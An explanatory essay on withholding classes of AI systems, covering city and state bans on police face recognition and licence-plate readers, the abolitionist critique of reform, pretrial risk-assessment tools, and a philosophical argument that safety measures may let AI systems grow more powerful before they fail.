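# Keeping the option of withholding AI systems open in safety governance

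## What it means to withhold a class of AI systems

Withholding a class of AI systems means deciding not to develop them, or not to deploy them, temporarily or permanently. Most AI governance starts later, when a system exists or soon will, and sets rules for how accurate, fair or well supervised it must be. American police use of face recognition, software that compares an image of a face with stored images to identify the person, shows how much these two starting points differ.

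Between 2022 and 1 July 2026, city police in Virginia could use face recognition if the software met a state standard. The Code of Virginia required an algorithm with at least 98 percent true positives in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, and with "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. A true-positive score is the share of searches in which the software finds a person who is among the stored images. It does not measure how often the software names the wrong person, which is the error that leads to wrongful arrests.

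On 6 February 2026, a day after residents had testified for more than three hours, the Milwaukee Police Department announced that its chief, Jeffrey Norman, would forbid all members to use face recognition, and that it would not acquire any "at this time". The department still thought the technology useful for finding violent criminals, but gave it up because "the public trust is far more valuable", according to the statement in FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*. Better accuracy would not have met all the objections, since the witnesses feared mass surveillance as well as mistaken identity, and a more accurate system would make surveillance more effective.

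### Stages and forms

A society can withhold a kind of AI system at four stages: it can decline to research it, decline to train it (training is the computation that turns data into a working model), decline to deploy it once it exists, or withdraw it from use. What remains differs by stage. A trained model that nobody deploys is still a file, and whoever holds the file can run or copy it later. Withdrawal leaves equipment and data behind. ABC15's *Tempe becomes first Arizona city to ban police use of automated license* reports that Tempe, Arizona, cancelled its contract for automated license plate readers, cameras that log passing cars, and switched them off in August 2026. The stored data remained, so the city's October ordinance ordered it destroyed, except for evidence and records that the law requires the city to keep.

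People who distrust the same technology often disagree about the stage at which to withhold it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) collects three positions on emotion recognition, software that claims to infer feelings from faces and other outward signs. The AI Now Institute, a research group, wanted it kept out of high-stakes decisions but did not ask for an end to research. The Brookings Institution proposed a ban only in federal law enforcement, because some applications might prove valuable and deserved study. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked for an outright ban. All three are proposals to withhold, but an objection to the outright ban, such as that it would stifle inquiry, does not apply to the other two.

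The decision can also take several legal forms. A prohibition lasts until someone decides to lift it. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, for example, no city department may "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition. Lawmakers can also lift only part of a prohibition, as the New Orleans council did in July 2022, when it voted 4–2 during a surge in violent crime to undo parts of a ban it had passed in 2020 (POLICE Magazine, *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition*, 2022). A moratorium halts work now, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. A conditional pause is a promise to stop work later if a named event occurs, such as a test result above a threshold.

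Under licensing, a class of AI systems is prohibited by default, but an authority may approve a particular applicant or system. Licensing counts as withholding only if that authority can really refuse. Pflugerville, Texas, adopted an arrangement of this type in October 2026. FOX 7 Austin's *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance* describes the city's ordinance as prohibiting face recognition "without City Council authorization".

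An individual's refusal to work on a system also differs from withholding it, because others still decide what happens to the system. Rachael Tatman, who worked on conversational software, told an audience of language researchers that the question "should this be built at all" mattered more than evening out accuracy between groups (Tatman (2020), in *What I Won't Build*). An engineer who decides that a system should not be built can refuse to work on it, but her employer can assign the work to somebody else.

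Newspapers and police departments do not distinguish between these forms. FOX6 reported that Milwaukee had announced a "ban" on facial recognition. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) quotes a message in which the department's chief of staff calls it a "moratorium". The announcement gave no end date and no condition for lifting the order, so under the definitions above the order is a prohibition, although a fragile one, since the chief who issued it can revoke it.

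### How to draw the class

A class of AI systems is a set of systems defined by use, capability, technique or intended users, rather than a single product. Tempe defined its class by use. Its police may not use plate readers, but other city departments may still use them to manage parking, provided that residents' data do not go to private parties or into searchable databases. San Francisco defined its class by technique, as any automated or partly automated process that helps identify a person, or confirm their identity, from their face (San Francisco Administrative Code). Read literally, that includes a telephone that unlocks by recognizing its owner's face. The ordinance also limits the class by user, since it exempts federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port. A class defined by capability, as in the 2026 bills on superintelligence, includes any system that can do a certain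 thing, whatever its purpose.

Sharma proposes a variant, "Impossible AI", for systems that are claimed to do something no system could do, such as infer criminality from a face. A regulator who uses this category need only show that the product cannot work, not that it causes harm. But the regulator does need agreement on what is impossible, and Sharma concedes that the usual examples are contentious.

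Wherever a council draws the boundary of a ban, some equipment will be hard to classify. In October 2026, Bloomington, Indiana, voted to ban plate readers and any surveillance camera whose footage could reach a third party, while allowing closed-circuit systems. Four downtown cameras were still under contract. Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026) reports that the ordinance's co-sponsor, Isabel Piedmont-Smith, said the administration could try to prove that these cameras fell outside the definition or formed a closed circuit, though she expected them to be gone within 60 days. The university's police and the state police keep their readers because the city does not govern them. The mayor of Pflugerville had the opposite worry, that a rejected product would return under a different name.

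A rule's reach depends on the actions it prohibits as well as the systems it covers. Since July 2026 Virginia's local police may not "purchase or deploy" face recognition unless a statute expressly authorises it. Milwaukee's officers sent images to other agencies that had the software and asked for a match, which is not obviously purchasing or deploying it. Virginia's wording doesn't make clear whether a department there that did the same would break the law. San Francisco's wording, "access, or use", leaves much less room for this practice.

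General-purpose models, which are trained on broad data for no single task, make it harder to define a class of systems to withhold. Suppose a police department installs an AI assistant that accepts pictures. The assistant may be able to compare two faces, although nobody sold it as face recognition. A ban on using AI for face recognition would leave the assistant in place, and compliance would depend on what officers ask it to do from day to day. A ban on systems capable of face recognition would remove it, and the department would also lose the model's help with translation and report-writing. Developers often find out what a model can do by testing it after training, which is late to apply a rule against building it. Defining the class by technique works no better where one general method produces both harmless and dangerous models. A legislature can still define a class, but it has to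 choose between a narrow definition that fails to cover a general-purpose model and a broad one that also covers useful systems.

### Reformist governance and its defenders

Reformist governance takes a system's existence as given and uses rules intended to make it safer, fairer or better supervised. Most law on cars and medicines in daily use has the same aim, so the label is not an insult. The standard tools are evaluations (tests of what a system does), audits (checks of records and results by somebody answerable for them), safeguards (limits on how people can use the system) and monitoring (a continuing log of how they use it).

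In a staff memorandum to Detroit's civilian police board, *Policy Division Memorandum on Policy Recommendations for Facial Recognition*, Hicks and White (2019) recommended audits for accuracy and racial bias, continuing training, a usage log that supervisors would review weekly, and a rule that a match never amounts to probable cause for an arrest. They also recommended banning some uses, including live video and immigration enforcement, and called for an annual report judging whether the technology was useful enough to continue, given its costs and lawsuits. A reform plan can therefore ban some uses of a technology and even set a date for considering whether to keep it at all, although in this plan the police department would write the report.

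Defenders of supervision argue that refusing a system gives up benefits that supervision would preserve. Milwaukee's police union objected to "removing critical tools altogether" when the department could have adopted oversight and safeguards. San Diego's mayor, Todd Gloria, made a similar argument about plate readers. After a council committee voted in October 2026 to end their use, he asked the full council to "allow the established oversight process to work" (KPBS's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026)). The evidence for the benefits comes mostly from the people who use the tools. Tempe's police chief told his council that some crimes had gone unsolved since the cameras were turned off, but ABC15 reports no number. At least one firm figure exists for the harms, the $300,000 that Detroit paid over a wrongful identification and arrest.

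Another argument is that use will go on regardless. In 2021 Virginia passed a ban that applied only to local police, and in 2022 its legislature replaced the ban with the accuracy standard. Delegate Leftwich, who sponsored the change, pointed out that the state police already had the technology and asked, "Do you want them to use it with guardrails or not?" (Security Industry Association, *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean*, 2022). Milwaukee gives the argument some support, since its officers borrowed searches for years on verbal instructions and the department's records of them begin only in 2024. But Leftwich left out a third option, which was to extend the ban to the state police.

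Defenders add that technology improves and that people learn about it by using it. Daniel Castro, vice-president of a technology policy foundation, told reporters in 2019 that a ban would leave San Francisco "frozen in time with outdated technology" (Las Vegas Review-Journal). Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project made a more cautious version of the argument to Milwaukee's commissioners. She said that the benefits are unproven and the risks are real, and that good practice is a community-led plan that begins with a pilot.

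These are serious reasons, and cities with the same facts have reached different decisions. San Jose kept its 474 plate-reading cameras in March 2026 but cut the storage of data from a year to 30 days and barred cameras outside abortion clinics and places of worship. Three neighbouring jurisdictions had already ended their contracts with the same vendor (myMotherLode's *San Jose restricts use of license plate readers*). Reform cannot settle whether to have the system. Bobby Nichols, who introduced Tempe's ban, acknowledged that audits had found no misuse by the city's officers. He objected to a business making money from residents' movements, which a clean audit does not address.

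### Four conditions for an open option

Whether a place could refuse a class of systems is a separate matter from whether it ought to. The test for the former used from here on is a working one, made for this purpose and taken from no statute. The option of withholding is open if:

1. refusal is a permitted answer, and the procedure does not merely ask how to proceed;
2. someone has authority to give that answer;
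3. the question comes early enough, before money and habit have decided it;
4. the refusal can be enforced.

A place may meet some of these conditions and fail others. In St. Paul, Minnesota, refusing license plate readers was a permitted option, but the city council lacked the authority to do it. The council voted unanimously in August 2026 for an end to the readers in the city and its county, but it could only ask the mayor and the county commissioners to act (FOX 9's *St. Paul City Council calls for end to Flock cameras*).

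The Virginia city did moderately well under the accuracy standard. The standard provided that its police "may" use face recognition, so they could decline. The department had to notify the city's governing body in writing 30 days before procuring anything, which was good timing, but it did not need the body's consent. The penalties applied to operators who ran unauthorised searches, so they enforced the limits on use but did not help a council that wanted no use at all. On 1 July 2026, the standard expired and the 2021 text returned. Use is now prohibited by default, and only the state legislature can change that. Enforcement is now the condition in doubt, because the revived section names no penalty.

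Milwaukee refused, but its refusal is less secure than the word "ban" suggests. The police chief had the authority to make the decision. The Fire and Police Commission, a civilian body, could probably have directed him to stop, although a 2023 state law had taken away its power to make policy. The city council could not have done so, because the same law lets it amend only an existing police procedure, by a two-thirds vote, and the department had not yet written one. The decision came before any purchase, though a company had offered free use in exchange for 2.5 million booking photographs. By then the borrowing had gone on for years, and one commissioner learned of it only at the hearing. The department that made the promise is also responsible for enforcing it.

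### The question in AI research

Six years earlier, on 29 January 2020, five scholars from Microsoft Research, Cornell and the London School of Economics had held a 90-minute plenary session on the general question at FAT*, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, in Barcelona. Work at the conference had mostly been about how to repair models. In their abstract, *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) instead asked "how, when, and why to say no". They said the session was prompted by campaigns for moratoria on face recognition and by technology workers' protests against certain sales.

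ACM FAT*'s *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* (2020) posed three groups of questions. The first concerned what the history of thought about technology could contribute. The second concerned the values on which practitioners should base a refusal and how they could defend it to their superiors. The third was political and concerned who should decide, and by what procedure, since an engineer may flag a project as unacceptable but the decision usually falls to people above her. Other questions in the abstract were what happens after a moratorium, whether its supporters want to reject a technology or only to wait for rules, and whether it is "even possible to regulate a technology out of existence." The speakers included academics and employees of Facebook, Google's Jigsaw unit and OpenAI.

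Barocas and colleagues justified the session partly by saying that the problem was "so infrequently discussed", though they noted that critical scholars who drew on the social study of technology often raised it, while people trained in machine learning seldom did. Four years later Sharma, who describes the aim as "refusing rather than reforming", wrote that a decision not to deploy "rarely happens" and cited the 2020 abstract in support. The abstract is thin evidence of how often such decisions happen, because it includes no count of cases.

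By 2026 the question of whether to withhold a class of AI systems had reached legislatures, because those who had been deciding it could not make their decisions last. City councils considered bans when residents feared that federal immigration agents would search data from local cameras, a danger that no accuracy standard addresses. AI companies paused some of their own work that year on terms they could revise themselves, while bills on superintelligence proposed to require a halt by law.

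## The argument that reform closes off refusal

Critics in the movements against prisons and policing argue that reforming a harmful system makes it harder to refuse. On their account, a city that audits its police force's face recognition this year will find it more difficult to give the software up next year, because the audit hands everyone a reason to keep it. This is the abolitionist critique, and writers on AI have borrowed it. Its premises are that:

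1. reform accepts the purpose of the system it tries to improve;
2. reform creates offices, experts and budgets that depend on the system's survival;
3. reform lends the system legitimacy, since officials can cite the new rules as proof that they have dealt with the complaint.

The critics conclude that ending the system drops off the agenda, without anyone having had to argue for keeping it.

The premise about purpose rests on the view that harmful systems are working as intended. *Reforms for Radicals?* (Stahly-Butts and Akbar, 2022) cites the organiser Rachel Herzing, who says that reformers think the American criminal legal system is broken, whereas abolitionists think it does what its makers intended. If the abolitionists are right, repairing the system helps it do the same harm more smoothly. Real Life's *Fixing to Die* applies this reasoning to large technology companies. It argues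 that a company apologises and promises improvements after each scandal, but another scandal follows because the harm comes from products working as designed.

Some reforms do put the purpose in question. The 2019 memorandum to Detroit's police board called for an annual report on whether face recognition was worth keeping. The other two premises are predictions about how people behave once a reform is in place, and the recent record of American cities is mixed. San Diego's mayor cited the city's oversight process as a reason to keep its license plate readers, but Tempe got rid of its readers even though its audits found no misuse. So the critique describes a tendency, and the evidence for it has to come from particular cases.

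### "Safety" and the demands it displaced

Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, made this argument about AI in general two weeks after the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Around the time of the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris had defined AI safety to include threats to humanity as a whole as well as threats to individuals and communities. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) called this smart politics because it united people who fear human extinction with people who object to AI's existing harms to workers and civil rights. But he feared that the critics of existing harms would lose out in this alliance. He argued that standards and reporting requirements may make a system safer without changing the constant surveillance and the decline of workers' power that, in his view, make AI profitable.

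Chen takes his precedent from *The First Civil Right*, a history by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s, President Truman's administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by declaring a right to safety, which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this definition made lawful violence more respectable. If the problem was violence that broke procedure, the remedy was a modern police force that followed procedure, and the government began building one. Reformers who wanted less state violence could then dispute only how fairly officials searched, arrested and imprisoned each person. Chen adds that these well-meant measures helped fill America's prisons.

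The history supports the premise about legitimacy, but Chen's step from policing to AI is a forecast, and he says only that the call for safety "may" narrow the debate. He also grants that AI should be safe and that many people are making it safer. His forecast depends on officials keeping control of what "safety" means, and Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, gives some reason to doubt that they can. A White House blueprint of 2022 used the word to cover discrimination and narrow limits on data use, while a California bill of 2024 used it for mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could satisfy either document and violate the other. Wang calls safety a boundary object, a term that lets groups work together without agreeing on a definition. Harris herself stretched it at the time of the summit, when she suggested that a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked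 explicit photographs faces an existential threat. On this view, campaigners can use the word to argue for refusing some uses altogether, and Wang points out that the European Union's AI Act already rejects certain uses as unacceptable risks. Chen's warning applies best where a government has turned safety into routine audits that cannot end in refusal.

### Surveillance bureaucracy in Los Angeles

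The most detailed account of the premise about offices and experts comes from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a group based in the Skid Row neighbourhood of Los Angeles that has campaigned since 2011 to end surveillance by the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). In *The Ghosts of White Supremacy in AI Reform*, the group uses the term "surveillance bureaucracy" for the oversight bodies, transparency requirements, regulatory criteria and audits that grow up alongside a police technology. The group argues that this bureaucracy makes surveillance normal by implying that there is a correct way to conduct it. In the terms of the wider debate, this bureaucracy is a source of lock-in, the process by which money, dependence and copying make a technology hard to withdraw.

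Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Data-Driven Policing* describes how this happened in Los Angeles. In 2014 the Vera Institute, a reform organisation, published a report with a federal agency that recommended data-driven strategies and held up an LAPD programme, Operation LASER, as an example. When residents opposed the programme, police officials used the report to defend it. The residents still won, and the LAPD ended Operation LASER in April 2019. A year later it stopped using PredPol, commercial software that forecasts where crime will occur. In the same month it announced "Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing", under which the police would keep mining data, now partly to measure their own fairness and efficiency. PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica and began to advertise transparency and accountability. According to the coalition, the police kept using the same data and policing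 in the same way, but with a new justification that was harder to attack.

The coalition also reports that New York University's Policing Project, which writes rules for police technology, took funds from Microsoft, Amazon, Axon and other companies that sell it. The LAPD hired the Policing Project in 2017 to help write its policy on body cameras, and after adopting the policy paid Axon more than $36 million for cameras and for storing and analysing the footage. This shows that some reformers have a financial tie to the survival of the technology they help regulate, but not that their advice is bad. Katie Kinsey, who spoke for the same project at Milwaukee's hearing on face recognition, told the commissioners that the technology's benefits were unproven.

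This testimony comes from one side of a long fight, and part of it counts against the critique. Los Angeles gave up two programmes within about a year even though it had a civilian police commission. The coalition regards the commission as a façade, but it used the weekly meetings to protest and apply public pressure. The campaign defeated two products but not the whole class of systems, and the department kept mining mass data to decide whom and where to police.

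### Reforms that weaken a system

Few abolitionists expect to end a system in one step, so they need a way to tell which partial changes help. The usual term for such a change, "non-reformist reform", comes from *Strategy for Labor* by the French socialist André Gorz, and it means a partial change that weakens a system and does not stabilise it. Gorz, who was writing about capitalism, wanted workers to start from what ought to exist, regardless of what the present system could accommodate, and he required that the people who demand a reform carry it out or control it. The geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore applied the distinction to the campaign against prisons. *Refusal in Data Ethics* (Barabas, 2022) quotes her definition of a non-reformist reform as "deliberate change that does not create more obstacles in the larger struggle".

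Marbre Stahly-Butts, who directs the organisation Law for Black Lives, and Amna Akbar, a law professor, turned the idea into a set of tests. In their framework a radical reform:

- shrinks the system that does the harm;
- tries out a different way of organising political, economic or social life;
- moves power to the people whom the system affects most directly;
- acknowledges past harm and tries to repair it;
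- improves those people's material conditions, or at least does not worsen them.

Stahly-Butts and Akbar apply the tests to police body cameras, which nearly half of American police agencies had bought by 2016. Cameras enlarge the system because cities spend more on policing. Sales at Axon, the largest manufacturer, almost quadrupled between 2014 and 2018. Cameras offer no alternative to policing, since they are based on the idea that violence is a fault of individual officers that recording will correct. Police departments mostly adopted them without consulting residents and then kept control of the footage, so even New York's civilian review board struggled to get it. Camera programmes do nothing to repair past harm. As for material conditions, an 18-month study of more than 2,000 officers found that cameras had no discernible effect on complaints or the use of force.

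Other cases are harder to judge. San Jose kept its plate readers but now stores their data for a much shorter time. That shrinks the system, because the police can search far less of anyone's past. It also lets the city describe its cameras as well regulated, which abolitionists argue protects them. The tests provide no way to weigh the smaller database against this added protection for the cameras. *Reforming Abolition*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, objects on this point that "non-reformist reform" is as elusive as the word "abolition" it is meant to clarify. Stahly-Butts and Akbar partly concede this, saying that no reform passes every test perfectly and that they mean the tests to guide discussion rather than give yes-or-no verdicts.

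*Reforming Abolition* also objects that people who reject reforms as reformist give up changes that would help those now suffering in the system. In Detroit, for example, a rule that a face recognition match never amounts to probable cause protects the next person the software misidentifies, whether or not the city later bans it. A campaigner who opposed the rule because it makes the software more respectable would leave that person unprotected for the sake of a ban that may never come. The test about material conditions helps guard against this mistake. But Stahly-Butts and Akbar also criticise measures that help people accused of non-violent offences but exclude those accused of violent ones, and a strict reader could take that as a reason to refuse early releases for anybody.

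The article suggests paying less attention to how much a person wants to abolish and more to why. This advice is useful to anyone who wants to withhold an AI system. The Milwaukee witnesses opposed face recognition for more than one reason, and an accuracy standard like Virginia's might have won over those who feared only mistaken identity.

### Pretrial risk assessment

American courts have tested the critique for longer than most institutions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home until trial and on what terms. Many defendants stay in jail because they cannot pay cash bail. A pretrial risk assessment is a statistical tool that uses mainly past records to score each defendant's chance of missing a court date or being arrested again. Its supporters hoped that scores would correct judges' biases and let more people go home.

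Barabas (2020), in *Beyond Bias*, argues that pretrial risk assessment tools examine the wrong people. They assess defendants, but jails filled up because judges made detention before trial common even though American law makes it an exception. The tools also measure something other than danger, because arrest records show where the police went and whom they stopped, as well as who broke the law. Under a 1987 Supreme Court decision, a judge may detain someone as dangerous if that person faces a serious charge and is a demonstrable threat to the community. Colorado's tool, however, counted any new criminal filing as a risk to public safety, including traffic and municipal offences.

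Researchers who noticed racial disparities in the scores tried to repair them, and they ran into a mathematical limit. Let *p* be the share of a group whom the police arrest again, *v* the share of high-risk flags that prove right, and *s* the share of those arrested again whom the tool had flagged. The false-positive rate, meaning the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool flags anyway, is then

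*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*.

Suppose that the police rearrest 40 percent of the people in one group and 20 percent in another. In both groups, 60 percent of the people the tool flags as high-risk are rearrested, and the tool flags half of all those who are rearrested. The false-positive rate is then 22 percent in the first group and 8 percent in the second. A high-risk flag indicates the same chance of rearrest in both groups, but people who are not rearrested are much more likely to be flagged if they are in the group that the police arrest more.

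Fairness researchers mostly treat this conflict as a trade-off for each community to settle. Others recommend good practice, such as checking the tool regularly against local data. Barabas replies that both approaches accept *p* as a fact about the people in the group. If heavier policing raises *p*, neither a different fairness criterion nor fresh local data will remove the error, because the fresh data come from the same police. The premise about purpose is most convincing here, because people trying to repair the tool take for granted that a court should predict defendants' arrests and go on to debate how to share out the mistakes.

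Her argument about accuracy is less secure. In the data behind the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known tool, the police arrested 7.2 percent of the high-risk group for a violent crime before trial and 2.4 percent of the low-risk group. Promoters said that the high-risk group was three times as likely to be arrested. Barabas answers that the tool was wrong about more than 92 percent of the people it flagged for violence, and that the most accurate forecast would be that nobody will commit a violent crime. Both descriptions are correct, because a tool can rank people usefully even if no group is likely to offend, as an insurer's tables do. But when the rate is this low, a "high-risk" label is dangerous because people can overestimate the risk it describes. In an experiment Barabas cites, people who heard that somebody was at "moderate-high" risk guessed a rate of reoffending more than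 double the true one. A judge who makes the same mistake will jail people whose actual risk does not justify it.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk score and directed them to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money up front. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and the increase faded as they returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. She found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differing regional trends.

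The tool did not empty the jails as its supporters had hoped, or worsen the disparities as its opponents had feared. These results show that a tool written into law can stay there even when it fails to produce the result the legislature wanted. They do not prove that the reform protected pretrial detention from abolition, because nobody can observe what Kentucky would have done without the law. It might have ended cash bail instead.

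The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit organisation that had promoted the tools for years, withdrew its support in February 2020. It said they could no longer be part of its plan for a fair pretrial system, chiefly because they rely on records that reflect racial inequality. Its reversal suggests that reform does not always give experts a lasting stake in a system. But the institute's decision did not bind any court, because the authority to withdraw the tools lies with the legislatures and courts that adopted them.

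Barabas had changed course before the institute did. In 2016 she belonged to a team that planned a platform on which courts could audit risk scores for accuracy and bias. The team invited community organisers to help design it, but the organisers refused. They said that the tools were wrong to study people awaiting trial when the problem was punitive courtrooms, and that the same court records could show how judges behave. By Barabas's account, the team dropped the audit and built a tool that estimated the risk that a given judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty before trial. This is an improvement by the tests of Stahly-Butts and Akbar, because the people closest to the harm redirected the project and the scrutiny moved to those with power, though the tool did not by itself release anyone. The case also shows that people can make an abolitionist critique of a technology without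 opposing data, or even prediction.

Other opponents pursued refusal and reform together. In 2018 a coalition of civil rights organisations attacked the use of arrest data to judge individuals, and in the same statement set out safeguards for places that already had the tools. This is roughly what *Reforming Abolition* recommends, rejecting the technology's foundation while still trying to help defendants who face a score.

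*Abolition by Algorithm*, also in the Michigan Law Review, reverses the critique and argues that algorithms could be used to bring about abolition. A state would rank prisoners by predicted risk, release the safest first, and continue until further releases would increase crime. The article calculates that an algorithm published in 2018 could cut pretrial incarceration by between 18.5 and 41.9 percent in this way, and that a newer one could free at least half of the prisoners eligible for parole. It starts from the failure of untargeted cuts. The share of Democrats who wanted to reduce police funding fell from 41 percent in June 2020 to 25 percent the following year, after a rise in homicides.

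The article also identifies a weakness in the usual fairness audit. Suppose a country's population is 12 percent Black, and 33 percent of its one million prisoners are Black. That is 210,000 more Black prisoners than there would be if the prison population matched the general population. If an algorithm reduces the total to 100,000 prisoners, 40 percent of them Black, the excess falls to 28,000. An auditor who looked only at proportions would still rate the new policy as worse, because the Black share of prisoners had risen.

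No jurisdiction has achieved reductions of this size, and *Abolition by Algorithm* attributes this to badly designed policies and probably inferior algorithms. Kentucky's experience fits that explanation, since its judges could still depart from the score. A law requiring them to release everyone below a threshold might do much better. The main dispute is therefore about the evidence. Nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if free, so researchers have to estimate the missing outcomes, and Barabas objects that the 2018 study did so using arrests, including those for minor technical violations. A deeper objection is to predictive optimization, the practice of deciding what happens to people by predicting what they will do. Someone who thinks it wrong to jail a person because of a prediction will not accept using the algorithm to decide who stays in jail, but may still prefer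 a jail population 40 percent smaller.

### When an evaluation supports refusal

Much of the best evidence against these systems came from evaluation, one of the reformers' own methods. Stevenson's study and the study that found no effect from body cameras were both evaluations. Without such studies, a council that wanted to refuse a tool would have only arguments to set against the vendor's figures. This is a strong reason to doubt that testing a system necessarily protects it from refusal.

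Barabas doubts that proof of harm ends many systems, and she gives two examples. In 2020, as the coronavirus spread through American jails, a Harvard research group launched a study of whether having a lawyer at the first hearing made release more likely. Critics at Harvard Law School replied that earlier research had already answered the question and that the money should be spent on lawyers. One of them, Katy Naples-Mitchell, said that officials demand far more evidence to reduce policing and incarceration than to expand them. In the second case, officials offered Barabas's team court data for a study of electronic monitoring, the ankle tags that track defendants. A widely cited study of the tags had controlled for 122 variables, but not for housing, employment or how strict the supervising officer was, which people who have been through the system name among the main causes of reoffending.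 The team declined the offer because court records would not show the harm that the tags do.

Her cases concern research that repeats a known answer or cannot measure what matters. They are weaker evidence against a test whose consequences are fixed beforehand. If a council resolves to cancel a contract unless complaints fall by a stated amount within a year, an evaluation can end the programme. Without such a rule, a poor result from the same evaluation is more likely to lead to a better version and another evaluation, because the council did not make refusal a possible outcome when the work began.

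An evaluation also covers only what it measures, which is the point of *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), a satire by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin. The satire is written as an earnest technical paper about a company whose algorithm selects elderly people to be ground into a nutritious slurry. The researchers check the algorithm for fairness, accountability and transparency. They find that it selects people from some demographic groups more often than others, and they correct the imbalance. They arrange for each person selected to learn the reason and have a few seconds to object, and they make the system's workings more open. The revised system scores better on all three criteria but still kills people for food.

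The thought experiment shows that a system can pass all three checks and still be unacceptable. It doesn't show that the checks are useless, or that performing them stops people from noticing the slurry. A defender of audits can fairly reply that the law forbids murder, so no auditor would receive such a commission. But most disputed systems have purposes that some people accept and others find abhorrent, and the law may not forbid them. Nabil Hassein, an abolitionist writer whom Barabas quotes, raised a real case of this kind in 2017. Companies were adding more dark-skinned faces to the data used to train face recognition, to make it work equally well for everyone. Hassein asked why Black people should want the police to recognise them more efficiently. In his view, the unfairness had given them a little protection, which the fix would remove.

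### A climb to Armageddon

A similar argument has come from philosophers who worry about human extinction. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne compare AI development to a climb in which the climber is bound to fall. Poor equipment means an early fall from a low ledge. Better equipment lets the climber get higher first, and then the fall kills him. They argue that some safety measures are like the better equipment, on three assumptions:

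- AI systems will at some point fail in a harmful way;
- the more powerful a system is when it fails, the worse the expected harm;
- safety measures tend to let systems become more powerful before they fail.

If all of these hold, safety work makes the expected outcome worse. As in the abolitionists' argument, a partial repair prolongs something that does more harm later. Abolitionists think that reform protects a system from its opponents, whereas here safety work protects it from the small early failures that would have limited its growth.

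The philosophers consider three replies. The first, optimism, is that failure is not certain, because safety research may improve fast enough to prevent it. The second, mitigation, is that failure will come, but we can look for measures that reduce the damage at any given level of power. The third, holism, is that safety measures should be judged together, since a combination may lower the risk even where a single measure would raise it. The philosophers raise several obstacles to these replies. Safeguards depend on fallible people, a problem they call bottlenecking. A very good safeguard only delays the failure, so it has to be close to perfect, which they call the perfection barrier. The balance between safety and danger also fluctuates, so safety will sometimes fall behind even if it is usually ahead.

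The argument depends heavily on how certain failure is. Suppose that a weak system would certainly fail and do 10 units of harm, and that safety work lets it grow until a failure would do 100. The safety work makes the expected harm ten times worse if failure remains certain, but reduces it if the chance of failure falls below one in ten. The perfection barrier concerns whether the chance can stay that low for long. Over long periods, the way risk accumulates supports the philosophers: a risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 63 percent over a century. But their argument also requires harm to keep growing with power faster than safeguards reduce it, and nobody has measured either rate.

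The argument also assumes that safety measures make systems more powerful, which is true only of some. A technique that makes a model reliable enough to sell brings in money for a larger one, while a test that leads a developer to abandon a model has the opposite effect. This distinction resembles Gorz's between reforms that stabilise a system and reforms that weaken it. It is just as hard to apply in advance, because the same test may lead one company to stop and give another the confidence to continue.

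Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's argument applies to measures that let AI systems keep becoming more powerful, so it does not count against withholding them. A prohibition on more powerful systems would limit how much harm a later failure could do. A moratorium would do the same, but only while it lasted.

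## Five grounds for refusing a class of systems

Abolitionists explain why refusal should stay possible, but keeping an option open gives nobody a reason to use it. People who want to withhold a particular class of AI systems usually give one or more of five reasons:

1. The system cannot do what its makers claim.
2. The system may predict accurately, but decisions based on its predictions are illegitimate.
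3. The system does more harm the better it works.
4. Nobody can yet control the system.
5. The system itself might suffer.

Campaigners often fail to distinguish these grounds, which can weaken their case, because in arguing for one they may concede another. In 2021 a US senator, Jeff Merkley, worried that emotion recognition would help governments pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. Sharma objects that Merkley thereby accepts the vendors' main claim, that the software can read emotions. His worry also supports only a narrow remedy, such as a ban at protests, which would leave employers free to use the software in hiring. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts and spreads the hype about its target.

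### Systems that cannot do what they claim

The case for refusing a product is much simpler when it doesn't work, because it has no benefits to weigh against its harms. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that critics of AI often overlook this argument because they assume, as vendors do, that the systems work. They took a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, picked out 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted the failures by cause.

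Most of the causes give no reason to refuse a whole class. In one case, the organisation that ran English tests for international students in Britain used voice recognition to find candidates who had sent someone else to take the test. It classed 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas even though it had nobody who could check the results. Experts later gave estimates of the error rate ranging from 1 to 30 percent. Raji and colleagues treat this as a design failure, because the system had so few protections for people who were falsely accused. Comparing voices is a feasible task, and a better design or a fair appeal would have prevented much of the harm.

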